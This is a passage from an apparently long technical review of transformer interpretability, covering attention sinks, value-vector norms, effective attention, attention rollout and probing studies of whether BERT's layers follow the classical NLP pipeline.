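Maiorca and colleagues also tried to predict the shared profile from properties of the words. Grammatical role, which included part of speech and dependency label, was the best group of predictors, ahead of spelling and punctuation, predictability, and word frequency. All the groups together reached a correlation of only 0.52, whereas a single model's plain attention reached 0.88. Grammar thus explains part of where attention goes. They had already removed the effect of position, so this is stronger evidence of a link with grammar than the alignment scores for GPT-2.

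## Does a large attention weight mean a large contribution?

Vig and Belinkov left attention to the first token out of their statistics for GPT-2, which excluded 57% of the model's attention. Similarly, in layers 6 to 10 of BERT, more than half of the attention goes to the separator token [SEP]. Most of the texts that Clark and colleagues used were 128 tokens long and contained [SEP] twice, so evenly spread attention would have given the two [SEP] tokens together about 1/64 of the total. If a large weight meant a large contribution, a token with almost no content would be the most important input to each model.

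### Attending to nothing

Clark and colleagues found that [SEP] gives more than 90% of its attention to itself and the other [SEP]. This counts against the first possibility they considered, that [SEP] gathers information about the whole passage for other heads to use, because [SEP] should then attend broadly to the passage.

They also noticed that heads with a grammatical function attend to [SEP] when the function doesn't apply. In head 8-10, for example, words that aren't nouns attend to [SEP]. They therefore suggested that attention to [SEP] is a "no-op", a programming term for an instruction that does nothing. Vig and Belinkov interpreted attention to GPT-2's first token in the same way and called it "null attention".

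To test the idea, Clark and colleagues computed how fast BERT's error in predicting hidden words changes with each attention weight. These gradients become very small for [SEP] from layer 5 on, where attention to [SEP] also becomes high. Attending slightly more or less to [SEP] therefore hardly changes BERT's predictions. But this measure, like attention saliency in ESIM, covers only small changes in attention. If [SEP] lost all its weight, the softmax would give that weight to other tokens, and the effect could be large.

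### Weight times length

A head can put half of its attention on a token and still take almost nothing from it, because the weights are only one of two factors in its output. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, wrote the output for token i as

yᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ), with f(x) = (x Wⱽ + bⱽ) Wᴼ

Here f turns a token's current vector into its value vector and then applies the matrix that mixes the heads' results. Suppose a token gives a weight of 0.9 to [SEP], whose transformed vector f(x) has a length of 0.1, and a weight of 0.1 to "garden", whose transformed vector has a length of 5. Then [SEP] adds a vector of length 0.09 to the output, while "garden" adds one of length 0.5, which is more than five times as long even though "garden" has only a ninth of the attention weight of [SEP].

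Kobayashi and colleagues proposed measuring this length, ‖αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ)‖, instead of the weight alone. They applied it to BERT on the Wikipedia texts from Clark and colleagues' study. [SEP], [CLS], periods and commas again had large weights, but they contributed little when measured by length. For [SEP], the weight and the length of f(x) had a rank correlation of −0.69, so a shorter f(x) tended to offset a larger weight. The correlation was −0.34 for [CLS], −0.25 for periods and commas, and −0.06 for all other tokens.

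This supports the no-op reading and helps explain the small gradients. As in ESIM, the gradient for a weight is a dot product with the vector the weight multiplies, so a short vector tends to give a small gradient.

The correction is smaller for ordinary words. Within a head, the length of f(x) typically varied by about 22% around its mean. This problem therefore affects the grammatical patterns in BERT's heads less than the attention to [SEP], especially as Clark and colleagues ignored [SEP] and [CLS] when they looked for the largest weight. However, averaged over all heads, the length of f(x) rose with a word's rarity (a rank correlation of 0.75), while the attention weight was almost unrelated to it (0.06). A heat map of attention weights is thus likely to overstate the contribution of common words like "the".

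Kobayashi and colleagues also tested their measure on word alignment, where correct answers exist. They trained a transformer to translate German into English and linked each English word to the German word with either the largest attention weight or the largest weighted vector. When the decoder's input is "a" and its next output is "student", the lower layers attend to "ein" and the upper layers to "Schüler", so they tried aligning the German word with the input word and, separately, with the output word. The table gives the error rates in percent.

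| Layer used | English word | By weight | By length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all layers | Being read | 68.5 | 60.4 |
| Best layer | Being read | 29.8 | 25.0 |
| Average of all layers | Being produced | 68.4 | 62.9 |
| Best layer | Being produced | 47.7 | 41.4 |

The best error rate, 25.0, was lower than that of the saliency method of Ding and colleagues, which Bastings and Filippova had cited against attention. It was between the error rates of two standard word-alignment programs, 28.4 and 21.0. Picking the best layer requires correct alignments, but for the word being read, the layer with the largest average contribution was also the best. For the word being produced, choosing the layer by average contribution gave an error rate of 83.0.

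### Vectors that cancel

Length ignores direction. Two long vectors that point in opposite directions cancel when the head adds them up, and a shorter one can then determine the result. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, therefore measure how far each weighted vector points along the output. If o is the output and vⱼ the transformed value vector of token j, the contribution weight is

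cᵢⱼ = (oᵢ · αᵢⱼvⱼ) / ‖oᵢ‖² = αᵢⱼ × (‖vⱼ‖ / ‖oᵢ‖) × cos(oᵢ, vⱼ)

The cosine is 1 for vectors with the same direction, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. Contribution weights sum to one, as attention weights do, but they can be negative. In this invented example, the output is (0.1, 0.3):

| Token | Weighted vector | Length | Contribution weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | (0.5, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
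| Second | (−0.4, 0) | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| Third | (0, 0.3) | 0.3 | 0.9 |

The third token has the shortest vector but contributes most, because the second undoes most of what the first adds.

Cunningham and Muça Cirone tested the measure on Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-7B. They ranked the tokens in every head, set the value vectors of the top-ranked ones to zero and measured how much worse the model predicted the text. Ranking by the absolute contribution weight worsened predictions the most in all four models and at every removal rate. Ranking by attention weight worsened them the least, and ranking by weight times length fell in between.

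In Llama-3.1-8B, attention alone explained 45% of the variance in contribution weight for tokens after the first, and attention times the cosine explained 83%. For the first token, attention alone explained only 8%. The contribution weight is defined as the product of its factors, so these percentages show only which factors vary most. The removal test is better evidence that the measure identifies tokens the model needs.

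Both measures cover only the output of one layer. A token can contribute a lot to that output and still have no effect on the answer if later layers don't use that part of the vector.

### Different weights with the same output

The value vectors create another difficulty. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) proved in *On Identifiability in Transformers* that for long texts, many different sets of attention weights give a head exactly the same output.

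The proof compares the number of attention weights with the number of constraints on them. In BERT, a value vector has 64 entries, so keeping a head's output unchanged imposes at most 64 independent equations on the new weights. Requiring the weights to sum to one adds another. A text of 128 tokens has 128 weights per row, which leaves at least 63 independent directions in which they can change. The softmax never produces a weight of exactly zero, so a small enough change in any of these directions keeps every weight positive.

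Jain and Wallace found different attention weights that gave nearly the same prediction. Here, different weights give the same head output, so everything the model computes afterwards is also the same.

Brunner and colleagues proposed removing the part of the weights that has no effect. Let A be the matrix of attention weights and T the matrix with the transformed vectors f(xⱼ) as rows, so that the head's output is AT. They split A into two parts:

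A = A∥ + A⊥, with A∥T = 0

A∥ is the projection of the weights A onto the directions that T maps to zero. The remainder, A⊥, is the effective attention, and it gives the same output as A.

In the earlier example, where the word scores are 4, 2 and 0, weights of (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) and (0.4, 0.6, 0) both give an average of 2.8 and the same effective attention, (0.56, 0.28, 0). These numbers no longer sum to one, and in other cases some are negative or greater than one. The method removes the ambiguity, but effective attention depends only on the value vectors and the output, so it cannot show which weights the model used or, in this example, whether the first or second token had the most weight.

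When Brunner and colleagues plotted effective attention, the peak at [SEP] in BERT's middle layers disappeared. Sun and Marasović (2021), in *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability*, checked this on five tasks, including the inference dataset RTE, using a classifier that sorts attention maps by shape. On RTE, the share of maps with vertical stripes, which mostly come from attention to [SEP] and [CLS], fell from 27.9% with ordinary attention to 11.5% with effective attention. The share with blocks, which show attention within one of the two sentences, rose from 4.5% to 32.6%. The classifier was trained on 400 hand-labelled maps of ordinary attention, so it may be less reliable on effective attention.

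Sun and Marasović found that effective attention gave less weight to [SEP] and punctuation, but not to [CLS]. Kobayashi and colleagues' measure had reduced the weight of all three. That measure accounts for each vector's length, whereas effective attention removes only the part of the attention weights whose effects cancel exactly.

The proof is also more limited than it may seem. BERT's ordinary and effective attention are identical below 64 tokens, so the problem doesn't arise for short inference pairs like the garden examples. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) adds that the proof considers only how a head uses its weights, but the head must first compute them from queries and keys, which limits the alternatives it could produce. Wiegreffe and Pinter had already made much the same objection to Jain and Wallace's alternative weights.

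### Words mix across layers

Even a perfect account of one layer would not show how much each input word contributes, because the layers below have already mixed information from different words. Brunner and colleagues measured this mixing in BERT by calculating each input token's share of a vector's total sensitivity to the input. The token at the vector's own position had a median share of 30.6% after layer 1, 14.4% after layer 6 and 10.7% after layer 12. In the last two layers, another token had the largest share at 30% of positions.

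Even so, Brunner and colleagues could use a trained linear map to identify which token in the sentence each last-layer vector had started from, with 93% accuracy. A line in a heat map from "playing" to "nap" in layer 10 thus connects two vectors that usually still identify those words but also contain information from much of both sentences.

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, introduced attention rollout to trace the upper layers back to the input. In their version, each layer's average attention W and the residual connection I have equal weight:

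Aₗ = ½Wₗ + ½I

Rₗ = Aₗ Rₗ₋₁, with R₀ = I

Suppose "kid" attends only to itself, and "slept" gives "kid" a weight of 0.6 in the first layer and 0.1 in the second. After the first layer, the position of "slept" consists of 0.3 "kid" and 0.7 "slept". In the second layer, the position of "slept" takes 0.05 from the position of "kid" and 0.95 from itself. The total share of "kid" is then 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.3 = 0.335, although the second layer's map shows a weight of only 0.1.

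Abnar and Zuidema also proposed attention flow, which treats the weights as the capacities of pipes and computes the maximum flow from each input word to a later position. They tested both methods on a small six-layer transformer that decides whether the next verb should be singular or plural. In "the key to the cabinets", for example, the answer depends on "key". They replaced each word in turn with an unknown-word token and recorded the change in the probability of the correct answer. The table gives the rank correlation between this change and the attention from [CLS].

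| Method | Layer 1 | Layer 3 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.69 | −0.11 | 0.29 |
| Attention rollout | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Attention flow | 0.32 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

In the upper layers, rollout and flow both clearly improve on raw attention. But raw attention in the first layer, where each position still represents its own word, did about as well as either method did in the upper layers. The advantage over raw attention also nearly disappeared in DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, after training on film reviews. In its last layer, the correlation with input gradients was 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow.

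Rollout uses only the attention weights, so a short [SEP] vector counts as much as a long one. It assumes that the residual connection always supplies half of each vector, and it leaves out the feed-forward networks. For these reasons, *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) treats rollout as a description of how attention passes information along, not of how the model's vectors change. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) notes that rollout also gives the same map whichever class scores highest. For the two sentences about the napping child, it would therefore give the same map for "contradiction" as for "entailment", as ESIM's attention did.

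In models like GPT-2, heavy attention to the first token makes this problem worse. Suppose every later token puts 57% of its attention on the first token in each of 12 layers. Rollout counts half of that, 28.5%, so each layer leaves 71.5% of the weight that had not yet reached the first token. After 12 layers, only 0.715¹², or about 2%, remains for all the other words. Abnar and Zuidema warned of a bias towards early tokens in such models and advised correcting for how many tokens each position can attend to, but that correction would not remove a bias this strong. The bias may also be one reason full rollout was a poorer basis for parsing than a simple average of the layers in Liang and colleagues' experiment.

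### Why attention sinks form

[SEP] in BERT and the first token in GPT-2 are both attention sinks, and larger models have them too. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) found that 46% of the heads in Llama 3.1 8B give the first token more than 80% of their attention on average, compared with 73% of the heads in the 70B model and 78% in the 405B model.

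Part of the reason is that the softmax forces even an idle head to put its weight somewhere. Barbero and colleagues also suggest why having many idle heads helps a model. Each layer averages vectors from different positions, and too much averaging in a deep network makes the vectors nearly alike, which erases the differences between words. Weight on a sink slows this mixing. If a model has one head per layer and every token puts 0.9 of its weight on the sink, at most 0.1 is left for ordinary tokens. A change in one word can then pass between ordinary tokens in three successive layers with a combined weight of at most 0.1³, or 0.001.

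The two states are easy to see in one head of Gemma 7B, which attends sharply to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the special token at the beginning of the text. The apostrophe has the longest value vector and the beginning token has the shortest.

Barbero and colleagues also changed a single word in Gemma's input, such as "greatest" to "best". The change spread much further through the other words' vectors without the beginning token. But the model always saw that token in training, so removing it can break the model in other ways, which weakens this evidence. When they trained small models with a fixed beginning token and then left it out, the prediction error rose from 2.69 to 7.56.

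Their comparison of context lengths avoids this problem. They trained models with 120 million parameters on texts of different lengths, keeping the total amount of text the same. Sinks hardly formed with contexts of 128 tokens and were much more common with longer ones, as the mixing account predicts. All the models still predicted text about equally well.

Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, traced how the smallest GPT-2 produces its sink. Leaving out the scaling, the score of token i for token j is

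sᵢⱼ = (xᵢW_q + b_q) · (xⱼW_k + b_k)

where the b's are learned constants called biases. Multiplied out, this contains the term b_q · (xⱼW_k), which doesn't depend on the attending token i. It raises or lowers the score of token j for every token alike, and for the first position it is very large.

GPT-2's attention to the first position stems from its position vectors, which it adds to the word vectors to mark each word's position. The first layer's feed-forward network turns the vector for position one into a signal with huge values in a few entries. The key matrices and query biases of later layers give those entries a large weight. Ran-Milo and colleagues altered each of these parts and measured the average attention to the first position in layers 4 to 11, on 300 texts of 40 tokens.

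| Change to GPT-2 | Attention to first position |
|---|---|
| None | 0.563 |
| First token's word vector set to zero | 0.561 |
| First position's vector replaced with the second's | 0.017 |
| Query biases set to zero | 0.251 |
| Three entries with huge values removed from the key matrices | 0.367 |
| Three random entries removed from the key matrices | 0.563 |

The first token thus attracts attention because of its position, almost regardless of which token it is. If an attention map links every word to an opening "Yesterday", we can't infer anything from this about the meaning of "Yesterday". But this circuit is specific to GPT-2. Models without query biases or without position vectors also develop sinks, so they must produce them another way.

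A model can also do without a sink if it has another way to switch a head off. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, multiplied each head's output y by a gate:

y′ = y ⊙ σ(xW)

The function σ gives numbers between 0 and 1, as in the gates of an LSTM, and x is the current vector of the attending token. The gate lowered the first token's share of attention from 46.7% to 4.8%. It also improved the models. In a model with 15 billion parameters, it reduced perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 6.03 to 5.76, a larger reduction than the researchers got by adding parameters in other ways.

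Gated models have cleaner attention maps, but reading them takes as much care as before. When a gate is nearly closed, the head still distributes its full attention weight over the words of the text, but very little of what the head computes reaches the output. Heavy attention to the sink signals that a head is idle in an ungated model, whereas in a gated model that information is in the gate, which the map doesn't show.

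### Sinks that change the output

*Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) finds that a sink's value vector is typically three to ten times shorter than other value vectors in the same head, but not zero, as the simplest version of the no-op reading would have it. The sink's vector also points slightly away from the others, which are roughly at right angles to one another or point in somewhat similar directions.

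Cunningham and Muça Cirone tested whether this small vector matters. In layers 2 to 30 of Llama-3.1-8B, they gradually shrank the first token's value vector to zero and left everything else unchanged. Perplexity rose steadily as the vector shrank, which should not happen if the sink only absorbed spare attention. They suggest that the many small weights on other tokens add up to an unwanted component in the direction those tokens share, and that the sink's opposing vector cancels it.

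This is consistent with the tiny gradients that Clark and colleagues found for [SEP]. They varied single attention weights slightly in a different model, whereas Cunningham and Muça Cirone removed a vector from 29 layers at once. Later layers may also have adapted to the sink's small but constant contribution, so suddenly removing it could have caused some of the damage.

*On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) describes the sink's contribution as a shared bias, since most tokens attend strongly to it and so receive nearly the same addition. In a model that reads from left to right, a special token at the beginning can attend only to itself, so its vector is the same for every text and can affect a prediction without carrying information about the input.

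Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026), in *BOS Summary*, let the beginning token attend to the whole prompt in one layer, without retraining the model. In four models that combine text and images, average accuracy on four benchmarks rose by 1.2 to 1.7 points over ordinary step-by-step prompting. The sink also weakened, and more attention went to the content of the prompt.

Whether a sink is inert can depend on the architecture. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) examined sinks among the image tokens of vision-language models. In models whose layers can all attend to the whole input, these sinks received 29% to 77% of the attention within the image but supplied only 3% to 16% of the output vector's length. Removing their contribution hardly changed the vector's direction (the cosine between the outputs before and after was at least 0.98).

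Some layers of Gemma-4 can attend only to nearby tokens, so they cannot reach the sink at the beginning of the text. In these layers, the image sinks had value vectors of ordinary size, and removing them changed the output's direction greatly, with cosines between 0.02 and 0.67. The two kinds of sink look the same on an attention map.

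## Do BERT's layers follow the order of the classical language-processing pipeline?

In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) trained probing classifiers on the vectors that BERT's layers produce, to find out how deep in the network different kinds of linguistic information become available. Other researchers often cite the study together with studies of attention weights, but it did not examine those weights. A layer's vectors contain everything that attention, the feed-forward networks and the residual connections have contributed so far, so the study avoids the problem that a large attention weight can contribute very little. However, it depends heavily on what a probing classifier's accuracy means.

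### The pipeline and the eight tasks

Before neural language models, programs often analysed text in fixed stages. A tagger labelled each word's part of speech, and a parser used the labels to work out each sentence's grammatical structure. Later stages found names, determined who did what to whom, and linked pronouns to the things they refer to. Each stage relied on the output of the one before, so an early mistake could cause errors in every later stage.

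In *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, Niu, Lu and Penn (2022) consider it rather naive to call the pipeline "classical". Early researchers in machine translation wanted each stage to pass on as much of a sentence's ambiguity as possible. The strict pipeline became popular only in the late 1970s and early 1980s, and its supporters soon called it a convenient abstraction.

Tenney and colleagues used edge probing, which puts different kinds of linguistic analysis into one format. A small classifier learns to label one or two stretches of a text from BERT's vectors for them. BERT doesn't change during this training. The table lists the eight tasks with invented examples.

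| Task | Input to the classifier | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | "garden" | noun |
| Constituents | "in the garden" | prepositional phrase |
| Dependencies | "kid" and "playing" | subject |
| Entities | "Disney" | organization |
| Semantic roles | "dropped" and "the kid" | the one who acts |
| Coreference | "the kid" and "she" | same person |
| Semantic proto-roles | "dropped" and "the kid" | existed before the event, among others |
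| Relations | "storm" and "flood" | cause and effect |

The classifier receives only the vectors for the marked words. It can identify "Toronto" as a sports team in a particular sentence only if BERT has already moved information from the surrounding words into the vector for "Toronto". Accuracy at a given depth therefore depends on how much useful context has reached the marked words by then.

### Mixing weights and cumulative scores

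Tenney and colleagues measured depth in two ways. For the first measure, the classifier reads a mixture of all the layers. Let hᵢₖ be the vector of token i after layer k, with layer 0 for the vector before any attention. The mixture is

hᵢ = γ Σₖ sₖ hᵢₖ, with s = softmax(a)

where training sets the scaling factor γ and one number aₖ per layer, separately for each task. The mixing weights sₖ sum to one, and their centre of gravity is

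Σₖ k · sₖ

If layers 0 to 3 have weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, the centre of gravity is 0.2 + 0.6 + 1.2 = 2.0.

For the other measure, they trained a series of classifiers. The first could use only layer 0, the next layers 0 and 1, and so on to the top. If Fₖ is the F1 score of the classifier that can use layers 0 to k, the gain from layer k is Δₖ = Fₖ − Fₖ₋₁, and the expected layer is

Σₖ k · Δₖ / Σₖ Δₖ, for k from 1 upwards

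Suppose the F1 scores at layers 0 to 3 are 70, 80, 88 and 90. The gains are 10, 8 and 2, which add up to 20, so the expected layer is (1 × 10 + 2 × 8 + 3 × 2) / 20 = 1.6. The initial 70 points don't count, because the classifier could get them from the words without context.

The two measures can differ for the same task. A classifier may get most answers right from low layers and still put most of its weight on a high one, since residual connections carry much of the information in low layers upwards.

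Tenney and colleagues measured how localized a task is by computing how far its weights or gains are from equal across layers (their Kullback–Leibler divergence from the uniform distribution). With four layers, equal weights give a score of 0, and weights of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give a score of about 1.22.

### The order in BERT-large

In the 24-layer version of BERT, the expected layers largely followed the pipeline's order. Parts of speech came first, followed by constituents, dependencies, semantic roles and coreference. In the study's abstract, entities come between parsing and semantic roles.

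Grammatical information was easier to localize than meaning. For the syntactic tasks, a few layers had most of the mixing weight. For relations and proto-roles, the weight was spread over nearly the whole network, and scores kept improving as layers were added, up to the top layer. Tenney and colleagues left open whether BERT has difficulty representing semantic information or whether such information is inherently harder to localize.

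For many tasks the largest gains came in layers 1 to 7, but the mixing weights were concentrated in layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues attributed the early gains to the classifier guessing many labels from shallow statistics, such as which entity type a name usually has. Only the harder cases require the upper layers. The expected layer therefore describes where most examples become easy to label, which may be well below the layer where BERT resolves the difficult ones.

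*What's so special about BERT's layers?* (2020) also found a similar order when it compared a Dutch BERT with multilingual BERT on four tasks. The order was roughly the same in both models, but the most informative layers were consistently lower in the multilingual one. Part-of-speech information was spread over more layers than the location of the best score suggests.

*Derivational Probing* (2025) applied the expected-layer measure to grammar alone. In both sizes of BERT, small structures, such as subject and object phrases, had lower expected layers than the sentence's overall structure. This suggests that BERT assembles phrases first, then combines them, much as a bottom-up parser does.

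### "Smoked toronto" and "china today"

The expected layer is an average over a dataset, and single sentences can depart from it. Tenney and colleagues recorded the classifiers' predictions at each layer for some ambiguous sentences, including one that begins "he smoked toronto in the playoffs with six hits". The entity classifier first labelled "toronto" as a place. In layers 3 to 7 it changed the label to an organization, which is correct because the word refers to a team. The semantic-role classifier had already labelled "toronto" as the thing being smoked by layer 2 or 3.

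A pipeline would have determined the entity type before assigning the role. Here BERT assigned the role first, which may have helped it correct the type, since a city is an unlikely object of "smoked". Tenney and colleagues took such cases as evidence that BERT can revise a low-level decision using higher-level information, which a strict pipeline can't do.

In the other example, the revisions did follow the order of the pipeline. The sentence begins "china today blacked out a cnn interview", where "China Today" is a news organization. The classifiers initially labeled "today" as an ordinary noun and a date. The part-of-speech label changed to proper noun in layers 3 to 5, and the entity label changed to organization in layers 4 and 5. In layers 6 to 9, the semantic-role classifier began to label "china today" as the one doing the blacking out.

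In these traces, a separately trained classifier makes the prediction at each depth, so some changes between layers may come from the classifiers and not from BERT. The study's abstract says that BERT "often" adjusts the pipeline in this way, but this claim comes from a qualitative analysis without a count.

Tenney and colleagues described their work as exploratory, and they studied only one kind of model. They warned that information may be present even if a probing classifier fails to find it, and that finding it does not show how the model uses it. They recommended combining probing with tests of a model's behaviour.

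### Longer spans need higher layers

*Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First* (Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend, 2021) reproduced the main results but offered a different explanation. Tasks differ in how far apart the words they involve are. If BERT needs more layers to connect distant words, a task could have a high expected layer because of that distance, whether or not it concerns meaning.

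They defined an example's context length as the largest distance between any two tokens in the marked stretches. They tested the 12-layer BERT on seven of the eight tasks, leaving out part of speech. For coreference, semantic roles, dependencies and relations, the expected layer rose as they included examples with longer contexts.

Average layers can be misleading when the tasks being compared differ in context length. Within every range of context lengths, entities had a higher expected layer than dependencies. But when Slobodkin and colleagues compared only entities with context lengths of 3 to 5 to dependencies with context lengths of 9 or more, dependencies had the higher expected layer. This is an instance of Simpson's paradox, in which a difference that holds in every subgroup reverses when the subgroups are combined.

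Suppose, for example, that the expected layer for dependencies is 3 for short examples and 6 for long ones, and that for entities it is 4 and 7. Entities are then one layer higher in both groups. But if 80% of the dependencies and 10% of the entities are long, and the total gain is the same in each group, the averages are 5.4 for dependencies and 4.3 for entities, which reverses the order.

Slobodkin and colleagues also compared pairs of tasks after giving both the same distribution of context lengths. One difference grew by 1.24 layers, a more than 50-fold increase, so it must have been only about 0.02 layers originally. Another shrank by 0.73 layers, or 86%. This decrease matters more because it nearly removed a difference that had looked real.

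By choosing context lengths separately for each task, Slobodkin and colleagues could produce only 196 of the 5,040 possible rankings of the seven tasks. Many of those 196 require datasets that no one would deliberately build. In the one ranking they spell out, constituents and dependencies still come first, and coreference and proto-roles come last. Their results are strong evidence against treating small differences between expected layers as stages of processing, but weaker evidence against a general tendency for grammar to come before meaning.

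Context length is also an imperfect measure of how much context a label requires. "Toronto" is a single word, so it has the shortest possible context length, but the classifier can identify it as a team only by using "smoked" and "playoffs".

### Niu and colleagues' reanalysis

Niu and colleagues statistically tested the pipeline order that Tenney and colleagues had judged by looking at their results. They numbered the eight tasks by their place in the pipeline and correlated these numbers with each of the two measures. The correlation was 0.933 for the expected layer but only 0.319 for the centre of gravity, which with eight tasks could easily be chance (p = 0.44). The evidence for a pipeline therefore comes almost entirely from the expected layer.

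They also objected to how the expected layer is calculated. It treats layer numbers as quantities, as if going from layer 1 to layer 2 took the same amount of processing as going from layer 23 to layer 24. Layer numbers give only an order, so in their view it is a statistical mistake to multiply gains by them.

A task can have a high expected layer even if its gains aren't concentrated in the upper layers. If each of the 24 layers contributes the same gain, the expected layer is 12.5, much higher than for a task with most of its gains in the bottom layers. The measure therefore can't distinguish a task that BERT solves around layer 12 from one that it solves gradually throughout the network. Niu and colleagues found that gains were more evenly spread for tasks nearer the semantic end of the pipeline, with a correlation of −0.869 between a task's place in the pipeline and how localized its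 gains were.

The published charts support this concern. The largest single gain came in one of the first four layers for all eight tasks, and in the first layer for six of them. Niu and colleagues ranked the layers from largest gain to smallest and used Kendall's τ to compare this ranking with the layers' order. τ is 1 if gains shrink with every layer and −1 if they grow with every layer. The researchers had to read the ranks from charts without numbers, so the τ values are approximate.

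| Task | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|
| Part of speech | 0.659 |
| Constituents | 0.413 |
| Dependencies | 0.493 |
| Entities | 0.377 |
| Semantic roles | 0.333 |
| Coreference | 0.428 |
| Semantic proto-roles | 0.370 |
| Relations | 0.261 |

If BERT handled a task only in its deepest layers, τ would be negative. All eight values are positive, so even for coreference and relations the larger gains tend to come in lower layers. τ tends to fall from earlier to later tasks in the pipeline, with a correlation of −0.793, but coreference has a higher τ than entities or semantic roles. Niu and colleagues concluded that the data fit another account equally well, in which BERT handles surface, grammatical and semantic information in parallel at all depths, with semantic information spread more evenly.

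Negative gains distort the expected layer too. A classifier that can use one more layer should do at least as well as before, but scores often dropped, probably because the extra layer made overfitting easier. Suppose the F1 scores at layers 0 to 3 are 70, 80, 90 and 85. The gains are then 10, 10 and −5, and the expected layer is 1.0. If the last score had stayed at 90, the expected layer would have been 1.5. The drop at the last layer makes the task seem to be solved earlier, even though the scores at the earlier layers are the same.

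### Surface, syntax and semantics in ten tasks

Niu and colleagues also re-examined a 2019 study by Jawahar and colleagues, who had concluded that BERT has surface information in its bottom layers, syntax in the middle and semantics at the top. The 2019 study probed each layer of the 12-layer BERT on ten tasks. The two surface tasks, predicting a sentence's length and which words it contains, peaked at layers 3 and 4. The three syntactic tasks peaked at layers 6, 7 and 9, and the five semantic tasks at layers 6, 7, 9, 9 and 12.

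Across all ten tasks, the correlation (τ) between a task's best layer and its level (surface, syntactic or semantic) was 0.596. Without the surface tasks it fell to 0.269, so the results barely separate syntax from semantics. The best layer is also unreliable evidence for an ordering, because distant layers can score almost the same. In predicting a sentence's tense, the scores at layers 6 and 11 differed by only 0.3%.

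However, three of the five "semantic" tasks were to predict the tense of the main verb and whether the subject and the object are singular or plural. Niu and colleagues agreed with a reviewer that these are arguably matters of grammar. If they count as syntax, the six syntactic tasks peak between layers 6 and 9. The two remaining semantic tasks, detecting a replaced word and detecting swapped clauses, peak at layers 12 and 9. This fits the pipeline better than the original grouping, though two tasks are too few for a firm conclusion.

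Niu and colleagues then ran the ten tasks with a new probe, GridLoc. Unlike Tenney and colleagues, who used the same mixing weights for every sentence, Niu and colleagues had their probe compute new weights for each sentence, first over the tokens within each layer and then over the layers. They trained it from 20 random starting points and recorded 30 rounds of training for each. Again, the layers separated the surface tasks from the rest (τ = 0.503 over all tasks) but hardly separated syntax from semantics (τ = 0.134).

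The layer that GridLoc weighted most varied between sentences, with a standard deviation of 0.6 to 2.4 layers depending on the task. For detecting swapped neighbouring words, the standard deviation was 2.16 layers with one random starting point and 0.78 with another. The choice of token was much more stable. For tense, GridLoc gave the most weight to the verb or its ending in nearly every layer, and for the number of the subject, it gave the most weight to the subject noun.

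The exception was the task of determining how deep a sentence's grammatical tree is. Prepositions and nouns are both parts of speech and belong to the same stage of the pipeline, but on average, prepositions received the most weight around layer 3 and nouns around layer 7.

GridLoc's weights are attention weights over BERT's vectors, so the 2019 debate about attention as an explanation applies to them too. Niu and colleagues argue that attention has generally proven a good sign of which features matter, and cite Serrano and Smith as well as Wiegreffe and Pinter. Serrano and Smith's results were less favourable than this suggests, since ranking words by gradients often identified the important ones better than ranking by attention. Residual connections also make the vectors of neighbouring layers similar, so training can shift weight between these layers with little effect on the answer. This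 may cause some of the variation between random starting points.

### Has the classifier just learned the task?

A probing classifier learns from labelled examples, so high accuracy may reflect what it learned in training and not what BERT's vectors contain. A classifier that memorizes "garden" as a noun can tag that word correctly from any vector that identifies it. In 2019, Hewitt and Liang introduced control tasks to detect this. They give each word an arbitrary label, so that "garden" might always be class 7 and "kid" always class 2. These labels have no linguistic content, and a classifier can only learn them by memorizing. Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

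selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

If a classifier reaches 97% accuracy on parts of speech and 92% on the control task, its selectivity is only 5 points, so the 97% is poor evidence that the vectors encode grammatical information.

The expected layer partly avoids this problem because it counts only gains above layer 0, where a classifier can already memorize words. But the classifier can still learn to combine pieces of context that BERT itself never combines, and those pieces become available at different layers.

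The distance between words affects probing classifiers as well as BERT. Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, trained structural probes, which reconstruct grammatical trees from the distances between word vectors, on layer 16 of Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and BERT-large. The probes linked neighbouring words too readily. When adverbs separated a subject from its verb, as in "The mouse quickly and silently moves", a distance of three words lowered accuracy on that link by about 40 percentage points. Accuracy also fell for links deep inside nested clauses. It depended little on how predictable the words were, which suggests that the probes respond to structure more than to familiar word combinations.

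The review by Graichen and colleagues includes 56 probing studies that report where in a transformer syntactic information is easiest to find. The most common answer was the middle layers. The studies typically described syntax as stronger there but not absent elsewhere, and they differed on where the "middle" layers end and the "upper" layers begin. However, the search for individual units that respond to grammatical contrasts, mentioned in the section on GPT-2, found few in the middle layers.

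Of 147 studies that used probing, 85% recovered syntactic information from a model's vectors. Graichen and colleagues caution that researchers are more likely to publish positive results. They also found that probing succeeded about equally often for all kinds of grammar, although the models' performance clearly varied by kind. Successful probing is therefore a poor guide to how well a model handles a construction. Agarwal and colleagues tested this directly in 2025 and found that the results of probing for syntax did not explain how well models did on targeted tests of grammar.

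### Layers of newer and larger models

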